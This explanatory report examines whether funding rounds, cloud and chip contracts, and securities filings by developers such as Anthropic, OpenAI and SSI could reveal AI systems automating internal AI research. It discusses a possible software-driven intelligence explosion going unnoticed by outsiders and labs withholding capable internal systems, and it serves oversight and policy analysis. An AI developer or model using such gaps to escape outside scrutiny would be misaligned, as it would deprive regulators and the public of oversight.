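# Funding rounds, chip orders and capital-spending disclosures as signals of an AI developer's internal progress

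## Why look for research progress in financial records?

Companies that develop advanced AI raise money from investors, order chips and data-center capacity from suppliers, and sometimes publish accounts. Their suppliers publish accounts too. Investors are the main readers of the resulting financial records, but an outsider can also search them for signs that AI systems have begun to speed up a developer's own research, which the developer may have no wish or duty to announce. Five kinds of record might contain such signs: funding rounds and what companies tell their investors, contracts for cloud capacity and chips, suppliers' results, the capital spending of the big cloud companies, and the developer's own securities filings.

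### A loop that starts inside the company

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do. A good deal of it has already happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code is only part of research, and Anthropic's staff still made most of the decisions about which problems to work on.

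*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research loop that could accelerate AI progress. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to a developer's effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems, and these enlarge the workforce again. If the loop greatly accelerates progress through better software alone, without more or better chips, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion. Software here includes algorithms, training data, code and the way a lab runs its experiments.

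Chan and colleagues single out software because a lab can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. The feedback loop they have in mind would compress years of progress into months or less. They judge that productivity gains had not reached the threshold for this by September 2026 but were probably approaching it, and it remains open whether diminishing returns or a shortage of compute (the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems) would stall the loop. Because the loop needs no extra chips, chip orders are an awkward place to look for it.

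The systems that matter most for the loop are used inside the company first. A developer can use a model for research while still testing its safety and preparing to release it, and may decide not to release it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. The most common reason was competition, since releasing a system would speed up rivals' research as well. The next was limited compute, because compute used to serve customers can't be used for experiments. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of compute might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries.

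These forecasts come from a small group, which was less united than that count suggests; 182 people had been invited. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected public release. The main argument for release was financial. A startup founder among the interviewees pointed out that the labs have to raise another $20 billion or so every year, and that investors want to see revenue growing. So the need to raise money is one reason internal capabilities become public.

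Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside noticing. They find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI in research or don't specify which indicators a company must report. Some developers volunteer figures, but unevenly. Chan and colleagues therefore urge policymakers to consider standardized reporting to governments and outside auditors, rather than leaving disclosure to market pressure. The reports would cover indicators such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency. One proposed indicator is financial and would show how a company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems as researchers. Accounting rules don't require that much detail, so until some other rule does, outsiders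 have to work with coarser numbers that companies publish for other reasons.

### What makes money worth watching

Compute is a developer's largest cost. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's compute bill at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. In 2025, its compute and infrastructure expense was 160% of its revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If a change in the lab made compute much more valuable to the company, the effect should show up in its largest expense, where it would be hard to miss.

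A developer's suppliers may also disclose deals that the developer has kept quiet. In May 2026, SpaceX filed for a share offering and disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the figure the same day. Anthropic's own filing became public five months later.

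Another reason is legal liability. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it, and a willful falsehood is a crime. A blog post about research productivity carries much less legal risk. However, the law protects investors mostly through deterrence, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Even when a figure for compute spending is truthful, using it as evidence about research requires a further inference, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

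### The chain from the lab to the public record

For an acceleration inside a developer to show up in a financial document, a series of things has to happen:

1. Something changes in the lab. A new model does research work that the last one could not, say, or experiments take days where they used to take weeks.
2. Managers notice. This is harder than it sounds. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the company's newest model as without any AI, and Anthropic itself thought the true figure somewhat lower.
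3. Managers revise their expectations of what the company will be able to build and sell.
4. They decide to raise money or buy compute on the strength of those expectations.
5. The company signs a contract, which requires an investor with money or a supplier with capacity to sell.
6. A document reveals the contract: a filing by either party, an announcement or a leak.

Financial records show what managers expected when they signed the deals. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so an order it placed in October 2026 reflected its expectations for late 2027 or early 2028. These commitments can be far larger than current revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has pointed out that Anthropic announced plans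 in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure while its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. The announcement is good evidence of optimism, but it doesn't show an outsider whether that optimism came from the company's research or its sales.

A developer's optimism about AI also doesn't translate into compute orders at a fixed rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a vast number of AI systems as able as the best human experts. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he wasn't buying more compute if such powerful AI was imminent. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, and that a company that signed for it anyway would go bankrupt if the systems didn't arrive until mid-2028.

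Amodei expected extraordinary progress and bought, in his words, an amount "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying". Someone who inferred his expectations from his orders would have badly underestimated them, because the orders also reflected how much suppliers could make and how large an error the company could survive. It is just as possible to overestimate a developer's expectations from its orders. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the risks, and if he was right, their large orders were not based on a comparable forecast, let alone a breakthrough.

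Financial filings can also fail to show a developer's compute deals separately. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces Anthropic's compute through the filings of the companies that sell it and finds that the two biggest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, are never listed separately.

A developer's chip orders can also rise with no change in the lab. Developers use some of their compute to develop models, including by running AI systems as researchers (research compute), and some to answer customers (serving compute). A surge in sales raises managers' expectations, and therefore their orders, just as a surge in research would. Anthropic stated in its S-1 that customers have consistently wanted more than its available compute could supply. A company in that position orders a great deal whether or not its research is speeding up. The strength of an order as evidence of faster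 research depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the order is if research has accelerated than if it has not. For a company consistently short of capacity, the ratio for any one large order may not be far above one.

### How one contract looks in different accounts

Reading these records requires knowing a few accounting terms, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a developer signs a five-year contract for $10 billion of cloud capacity, starting next year. The contract is take-or-pay, meaning the developer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

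When the developer signs, it spends nothing but takes on a $10 billion purchase commitment, a contractual promise to buy in future periods. The cloud company adds $10 billion to its remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, commonly called backlog. To deliver the service, the cloud company builds a data center and fills it with chips, which counts as capital expenditure, or money spent on long-lived assets. When the service starts, the cloud company's backlog shrinks as it turns into revenue. The developer begins to record about $2 billion a year in operating costs, the expenses of running the business in a given period, but it never records any capital expenditure.

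Unlike a purchase of cloud services, a lease gives the tenant the use of a particular asset, such as a building or a set of chips, for a fixed term. Under US accounting rules, the tenant records the lease on its balance sheet only when the asset is ready for use. Until then, the tenant discloses it in the notes to the accounts, so a very large commitment can be missing from the main statements for a year or two.

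Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta own most of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google's and Meta's large capital expenditure figures therefore mix AI research with everything else the companies do; about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. A renter's capital expenditure is small and leaves out nearly all the hardware it uses, because other companies buy that hardware. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment. Global Data Center Hub found in the S-1 that by June 30 Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, and that its purchase commitments had risen from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. In one reported arrangement, described in Augment's *Anthropic's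 S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic.

Commitments also need careful reading, because much of the money may not be due for years. An amendment to the S-1 on November 10 put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, but only $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 30, and the rest stretches as far as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A contract's headline value can also be much larger than what the buyer must pay. According to the passage of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) reproduced, either side could end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. On those terms, the deal was worth nearly $45 billion if it ran to the end, but Anthropic was committed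 to only about $3.75 billion at any one time.

Operating costs have a different weakness because they combine price and quantity. Anthropic's total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. Some of the increase in expenses therefore came from a higher price per chip-hour, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic's computing grew, let alone its research.

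Developers are also sellers, so they have backlogs too. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's backlog was about $10.8 billion in June 2026. That is very small compared with its commitments, because most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice.

Private companies tend to report sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often from a single month, scaled up to a full year. No accounting standard defines it, and for a fast-growing company the figure depends heavily on the period chosen. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's run-rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion over the first quarter of 2026. The company recorded about $4.7 billion in revenue that quarter, or about $19 billion at an annual rate.

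## What do funding rounds and investor communications reveal?

A private developer doesn't have to publish accounts, so much of what outsiders know about its finances comes out when it raises money. To persuade investors to buy shares, it has to show them figures and forecasts that it would otherwise keep private. Some of these later become public through announcements, leaks and the filings of investors that are listed companies.

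### How a private round works

A funding round usually begins when the company and a lead investor agree on the main terms, such as the amount and the price. Before they pay, investors check the company's claims. The company gives people who have signed a nondisclosure agreement access to a data room, an online store of confidential documents such as accounts, forecasts and major contracts. An AI developer may also demonstrate models it hasn't released. The investors then buy newly issued shares, normally preferred stock, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders do if the company closes or is sold at a low price.

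A company's valuation is its price per share multiplied by its number of shares. A post-money valuation includes the cash raised in the round, while a pre-money valuation excludes it. OpenAI announced a round in February 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to GeekWire. When the round closed on March 31, investors had committed $122 billion, which brought the post-money valuation to $852 billion. That valuation is based only on the price these investors agreed to pay for a stake of about 14%.

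A funding commitment can exceed the cash a company has received, because investors often pay in tranches, or installments, and may owe the later ones only if the company meets agreed conditions. The Reuters article *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to pay OpenAI $30 billion in three installments. A company can also borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares, often at a discount to the price in the next round. Because the notes can leave the share price open, a developer can raise billions without giving outsiders a new valuation.

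Outsiders usually learn only a funding round's total, the valuation and the investors' names. They know more about Amazon's part in the OpenAI round because Amazon is a listed company and filed the investment agreement with the SEC. But GeekWire found that the public version left out both the milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay a further $35 billion and the events that would cancel that obligation. The filing also left out the cloud contract the two companies signed the same day. The companies had been under a nondisclosure agreement since May 2023, nearly three years before they announced the investment.

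### Cash, expectations and appetite

A funding round can be large because the developer needs the cash, because it expects to use the money well, or because investors are eager to own AI companies. Only the developer's expectations have much to do with its research, and a big compute bill or strong investor demand can easily have a greater effect on the size of the round.

A company with compute bills as large as OpenAI's has to find enormous sums whether its research is accelerating or merely continuing. In February 2026, OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026). Spread evenly over five years, that is $120 billion a year, so even its record funding round would cover only about one year.

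Managers' expectations are also hard to infer from a share sale. If managers privately knew that a research loop was working and that the company would be worth far more in a year, they would have a reason to wait or borrow, because selling shares now would give new investors part of that gain. They would still sell if they thought extra compute today was worth more than the shares they gave up. A large share sale is therefore compatible with both great confidence and doubt about the research.

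Investor demand affects funding across the whole AI sector at once. AI companies took in more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would "effectively index" the big AI companies by buying into all of them. An investor who does that isn't judging any one lab's research. Investors who pick individual companies have a mixed record. S&P Global revisited 14 startups that were generative AI front-runners in early 2024 and found that, two years later, nine had stalled and been overtaken, judged by growth in valuation.

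Comparing a developer's valuation with its rivals' valuations over the same months removes some of the effect of investors' overall demand for AI companies. If only one company's valuation jumps, the cause is probably specific to that company, though it is most likely sales rather than internal progress.

### OpenAI's $852 billion

When the round closed, OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, so investors paid a steep price of about 35 times its annualized revenue. But they also had OpenAI's forecast of more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030, reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) from a person familiar with the matter. The valuation is only about three times that figure. Reaching it from 2025 revenue of $13 billion would require growth of about 85% a year for five years. Anyone who believed the forecast could justify the price without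 assuming that AI systems would take over OpenAI's research.

*OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the same commercial case, citing more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and a fivefold rise in three months in users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its main argument is that more compute produces better models, which make better products, which bring in revenue to buy more compute. This cycle depends on customers, whereas a research loop could run without them. The announcement never mentions AI systems doing the company's own research, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set a public target for that five months earlier, so the omission did not mean that OpenAI had no such plans.

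One part of the round did look like a research signal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion as contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The earlier report that Reuters relayed gave the milestone as artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", but that doesn't rule out a payment that falls due when AGI is reached. Such a clause would be close to ideal for outsiders, because a listed company would have to make a payment, and report it, when a developer's technology reached a set milestone.

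By July 31, 2026, Amazon had paid all of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* lists the payments from Amazon's filing: $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese digest of a Financial Times report, says OpenAI had not reached the milestone either. According to the digest, Amazon agreed to pay in full because OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April, which left it free to use Amazon's cloud.

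A second-hand digest is weak evidence, but the terms that GeekWire described support the same conclusion. Reaching the milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days. Amazon instead paid part of the money by the end of June and the rest later, and the agreement let it buy shares early at any time, so the $13.7 billion, at least, looks voluntary. Amazon's investment more likely resulted from a change in a cloud contract than from a technical breakthrough, but outsiders could not tell which from Amazon's filing alone.

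### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Some developers have raised billions without a product, so their valuations can't be based on current sales. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, was about five months old when it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 in its seed round, the first sale of shares to outside investors. Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, gave its post-money valuation as $5.1 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026).

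David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence had only five months to produce results before it raised $1.1 billion. According to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*, the company had no revenue and no public roadmap, and investors were backing a thesis and Silver's record. At Google DeepMind, he had led the creation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B* notes that AMI Labs, co-founded by Yann LeCun, had raised $1.03 billion the month before. Because well-known scientists can raise a billion dollars before they have produced anything, a round of that size is weak evidence of internal progress.

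Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. According to FutureSearch, which publishes machine-made forecasts, SSI had raised $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. In July 2026 it announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. The company explained the timing by saying, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

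SSI named its research as the reason for buying compute, and because it has no customers, nearly all of the new capacity should go to research. Its investor, Nvidia, also gained access to SSI's closely guarded research, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). An investment by a technically expert company that has seen the work is better evidence of progress than a press release.

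But Nvidia makes the chips that SSI needs, and can expect to get some of its money back in orders. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) also reports, citing two people briefed on the deal, that it came together within weeks. The companies didn't publish any terms, so even the $5 billion figure comes from an unnamed source. Without a new valuation, outsiders also can't tell how much more Nvidia thought SSI was worth than investors did in 2025.

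The deal is reasonable evidence that SSI had found something it wanted to try at larger scale, but much weaker evidence of AI R&D automation. Research can be "worth scaling" because people have found a promising training method, even if AI systems are doing no more of the work than before.

### Claims that outsiders can check

A developer raising money benefits from making its research sound as advanced as possible. US law against securities fraud covers private share sales too, but it is hard to prove that a vague claim about research productivity was false, and missing an ambitious target isn't fraud. Targets with a date are more useful because outsiders can later compare them with what happened.

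OpenAI set such targets in October 2025. Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He was speaking on a public livestream, but investors had reason to listen. Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that OpenAI completed a restructuring the same day, which made it easier to raise capital.

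On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built its automated research intern. By its definition, the intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, measured the result and graded itself. Hitting the date is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that fell somewhat short could have settled on a looser definition. The objection doesn't show that OpenAI's claim was false.

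Commercial forecasts are easier to check than research targets because revenue and users are easier to count. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion beat a projection of $10 billion, according to Reuters. It only narrowly beat a higher projection of $12.7 billion that had also circulated. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, PYMNTS reported. The revenue forecasts were therefore too low and the user forecast too high, which is about what honest uncertainty would produce. Outsiders can't score the research targets, including the one for March 2028, in the same way unless someone fixes the test in advance.

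OpenAI's spending plans didn't track its research targets in any simple way. In October 2025 it presented those targets alongside a $1.4 trillion compute plan. By February 2026 the figure being cited was $600 billion through 2030. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of spending, so the lower one isn't necessarily a cut. Still, anyone who judged research progress by the size of the plan would have concluded in February that research was going badly, about half a year before OpenAI said it had met its first research target.

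### Would a developer with a working loop tell its investors?

People who study AI disagree about how a developer would behave once its research loop was clearly working. Some expect it to tell investors, because evidence that it was pulling ahead would attract funding better than anything else. It would want the money for compute to run more experiments and more AI researchers, and its rivals would be trying to do the same. A developer that kept its best system to itself would earn nothing from it directly, so it would have to show investors the system to get credit for it. The startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed was thinking of this sort of pressure.

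Others expect the developer to stay silent, because an announcement could prompt rivals to work harder, attract spies, and lead a government to restrict the project or take it over. The developer could keep selling older models to cover its costs. And if the loop compressed years of progress into months, it might finish on chips the company already had, before the next funding round was due.

The disagreement matters because it determines how outsiders should interpret silence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten developers with a working loop would claim that AI was greatly speeding up their research, and that six in ten without one would too. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and would raise an outsider's estimate that a developer has a loop from 20% to about 27%. Silence would lower it to about 6%. Now suppose instead that only half of the developers with a loop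 would make the claim. Silence would then raise the estimate slightly, to about 24%, and the claim would slightly lower it.

So far, developers have mostly been open about their progress. OpenAI publicized its targets, and Anthropic published figures on how much of its code Claude writes. But these disclosures concerned partial automation, and the companies made them when they had little to lose and the publicity helped with fundraising and recruitment. They are poor evidence of what the same companies would disclose about a system that gave them a decisive lead.

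The argument that a developer would need no new money depends on how long the loop takes. OpenAI's $122 billion, once paid, would cover about a year of its planned compute spending before counting any revenue, which is more than enough for a loop that runs for a few months. If progress speeds up over several years, the company will have to return to investors repeatedly, and each round will give it another reason to tell them about its progress.

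A developer can also share information with its investors without telling the public, but this is harder when it has many investors. OpenAI's announcement names more than two dozen, and over $3 billion came from individuals through their banks. With that many people involved, leaks are likely, and OpenAI's revenue forecasts did reach reporters. SSI let Nvidia see its research, and the public learned that Nvidia had access but not what it saw. A developer with something to hide would probably prefer one rich investor to many, and a chip supplier suits that role because it can judge the work and provide the hardware.

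### When lenders and suppliers pay for the build-out

A developer can also expand its compute without selling many shares. In a study published in August 2026, Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the build-out that Anthropic had announced the previous November. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Other companies, not Anthropic, borrowed the money on the strength of Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

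About $34.5 billion of this is the Apollo-led debt for the Google chips that Anthropic leases. Anthropic's payments over five years cover the interest and repay the loans. If it stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies hardware for these systems, has promised to cover much of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive.

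The data centers are financed in a similar way. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. A firm called Fluidstack will rent the finished space and supply it to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Google and Broadcom profit when more of these chips go into use, so they have a reason to use their good credit to support a customer with a short financial history.

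The interest rates on the chip debt give some idea of what Broadcom's guarantee is worth. The largest portion, which Broadcom backs, pays 5.75%, while a further $4.5 billion without its backing pays 8.5%. Epoch AI notes that this gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the guarantee's value, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment. Some investors accepted this position anyway, which shows that they were willing to bet on Anthropic's ability to pay.

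The lenders would get only the agreed interest even if the developer's research took off, whereas a shareholder could make many times the original investment, so the lenders weren't betting on a research breakthrough. Lenders care mainly about whether the rent will arrive and what the chips would sell for if it didn't. Even if Anthropic had shown them strong evidence of a research loop, it might have affected the interest rate only slightly.

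With this kind of financing, a developer can add a gigawatt of capacity without an equity round, and a large round doesn't necessarily mean a lot of new compute is coming. S&P Global adds that hardware-backed debt and deals in which cloud companies invest in their own customers obscure how much cash the leading labs need. The borrowing leaves evidence, but it tends to appear in the records of lenders, landlords and chip suppliers.

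Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Its evidence comes from one fast-growing company during a period of easy credit. S&P Global was more pessimistic in February 2026 and thought it more likely than not that the labs' revenue would never fully catch up with the spending they had committed to. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, which made lending to the labs look much safer. If lenders become more cautious, developers will have to sell more shares to pay for the same compute, and their funding rounds could grow with no change in their research.

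## What do cloud contracts and chip orders reveal?

However a developer finances its compute, it has to sign contracts that set how much capacity it will get, when the capacity arrives, how long it lasts and how either side can leave. An outsider can infer a good deal from these terms about what managers expected when they signed, and much less from the total price, which usually makes the headlines.

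### Five ways to buy compute

Anthropic's biggest cloud contracts are take-or-pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums from the company's amended filing of November 2: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it pays the difference.

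The three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts' terms. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or nearly $40 billion at an annual rate. The company was therefore already spending more than the minimums require, though it has other suppliers to pay and the real payments may rise over time. To sign these contracts, managers had to believe that the company would still need a lot of compute in the 2030s, but not that its research was about to speed up.

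Chip leases through a separate company, as in the Apollo-led deal, concentrate the spending in fewer years. According to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*, a Reuters story about a confidential draft of the S-1, Anthropic had about $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases, which neither side can cancel unless there is a default. The leases run for five years, so once all have started they will cost about $32 billion a year, nearly as much as the three cloud minimums combined. A developer that leases particular chips for five years expects to use them heavily as soon as they arrive, so the lease's start date is a better sign of when it expects to need compute than a ten-year cloud minimum is.

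A developer can also order or lease chips directly and put them in a building that another company runs. Anthropic does this under the name Anthropic Direct, committing to the building first and holding off on chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), so reserving the building is a bit like buying an option on the compute for perhaps a fifth of the full cost. The later chip order deserves more weight as a signal of progress, because by then managers know more and are risking more money.

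Some contracts depend on conditions that may not be met. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its site. Nscale, another cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. AMD agreed to supply capacity expected to exceed $20 billion and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, subject to terms on pricing and financing. If this capacity never arrives, the reason may be a supplier's trouble getting financing rather than a change in Anthropic's plans.

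Renting an existing cluster is the quickest way to get compute, but it costs more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, equal to about half of its compute and infrastructure expense for the period. The company plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open.

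### Dates, exits and chip types

Two contracts of similar size can reflect expectations about different years. Anthropic signed its Microsoft contract in November 2025, but payments only began a year later, so the deal was mostly a forecast. The Amazon contract, signed in April 2026 with money owed from May, also met a need that Anthropic already had. The minimum in the Microsoft contract rose from $31.4 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September to $44.9 billion in November, and this increase is newer evidence about Anthropic's expectations than the original signature.

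The length of a contract can reflect the seller's needs more than the buyer's. Some of Anthropic's power and data-center arrangements run for 20 years, and Global Data Center Hub explains that a gas plant or a grid upgrade needs a customer who will pay for decades. A developer that wants the power has to accept those terms even if it can't predict what AI will look like in 2045. The chips in the building will wear out or become obsolete and have to be replaced several times before the power contract ends.

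Exit terms are more useful, because they show how much a company was willing to lose if it was wrong. The terms depend partly on the type of chip. A landlord with Nvidia chips can find another tenant fairly easily, since many AI companies use them. Google's chips probably have fewer potential users, which may be one reason the Broadcom leases are so hard to cancel.

The type of chip is a weaker clue to how the developer will use it. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to divide its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. When a company can move work between four kinds of chip, its choice may depend mainly on price and on which supplier can deliver.

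### The SpaceX agreements

Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the announcement gave no price, contract length or exit terms. Two weeks later, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed, in a passage reproduced by Willison, that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months, and put the capacity at about 325,000 chips across two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II.

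An outsider can use those details to calculate a price. Dividing $1.25 billion by 325,000 chips gives about $3,850 per chip per month, or roughly $5.30 an hour. When only operating costs are disclosed, an outsider can't tell whether a developer bought more computing or paid more for each chip-hour. A contract that discloses both the total price and the quantity avoids this problem.

The terms soon changed. Anthropic's draft prospectus in September described up to $84.5 billion of spending on this capacity, and the figure rose to $120.5 billion in the public version in October. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Cape Fear Advisors gives no chip count for the new terms, so the roughly 2.5-fold increase in the monthly rate could come from more chips, newer chips or higher prices.

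The companies also postponed the earliest date either can give notice, to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The agreements could therefore end in early April and late May 2027 at the earliest. If Anthropic pays the full rate from December, it will owe between $12 billion and $19 billion by those dates, or only 10% to 15% of the $120.5 billion. The range depends on how the monthly fee divides between the two agreements.

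The 90-day exit is weak evidence that Anthropic doubted how much compute it would need, because Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote on X that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The later change is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic more than doubled its monthly payment and gave up the freedom to leave before 2027, and in return SpaceX could not take the chips back before then.

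When a company buys compute for immediate use, it signals something different from an order for 2027. Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so an order for 2027 reflects a forecast of its needs. If it pays extra for chips it can use this month, that forecast was probably too low when it last ordered. A research loop that surprised managers could easily lead to such a purchase, because they would want to run more experiments and more AI researchers.

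A surge in customers would lead to the same purchase, and Anthropic had one. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, just before it signed with SpaceX. Anthropic also says in its filing that it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand". The SpaceX deal is good evidence that Anthropic needed more compute than it had planned for, but sales growth is enough to explain why.

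### When the seller has to report the deal

The SpaceX agreement is an example of disclosure by a counterparty, the company on the other side of a deal. SpaceX had to tell prospective investors about a customer that would pay it $15 billion a year.

But SpaceX didn't publish the contracts themselves. US rules let a company leave out of its filings contracts made in the ordinary course of business, with a few exceptions, such as contracts its business substantially depends on. On May 29, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else, and that a contract either side could end in 90 days was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

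By the third quarter, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from one customer, identified in the company's quarterly report only as "Customer B". *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on a person familiar with the matter, that Customer B is Anthropic. The amounts are consistent with this, since Customer B paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the quarter and Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute. But an outsider with only SpaceX's regular reports would not have known whose spending was growing so fast.

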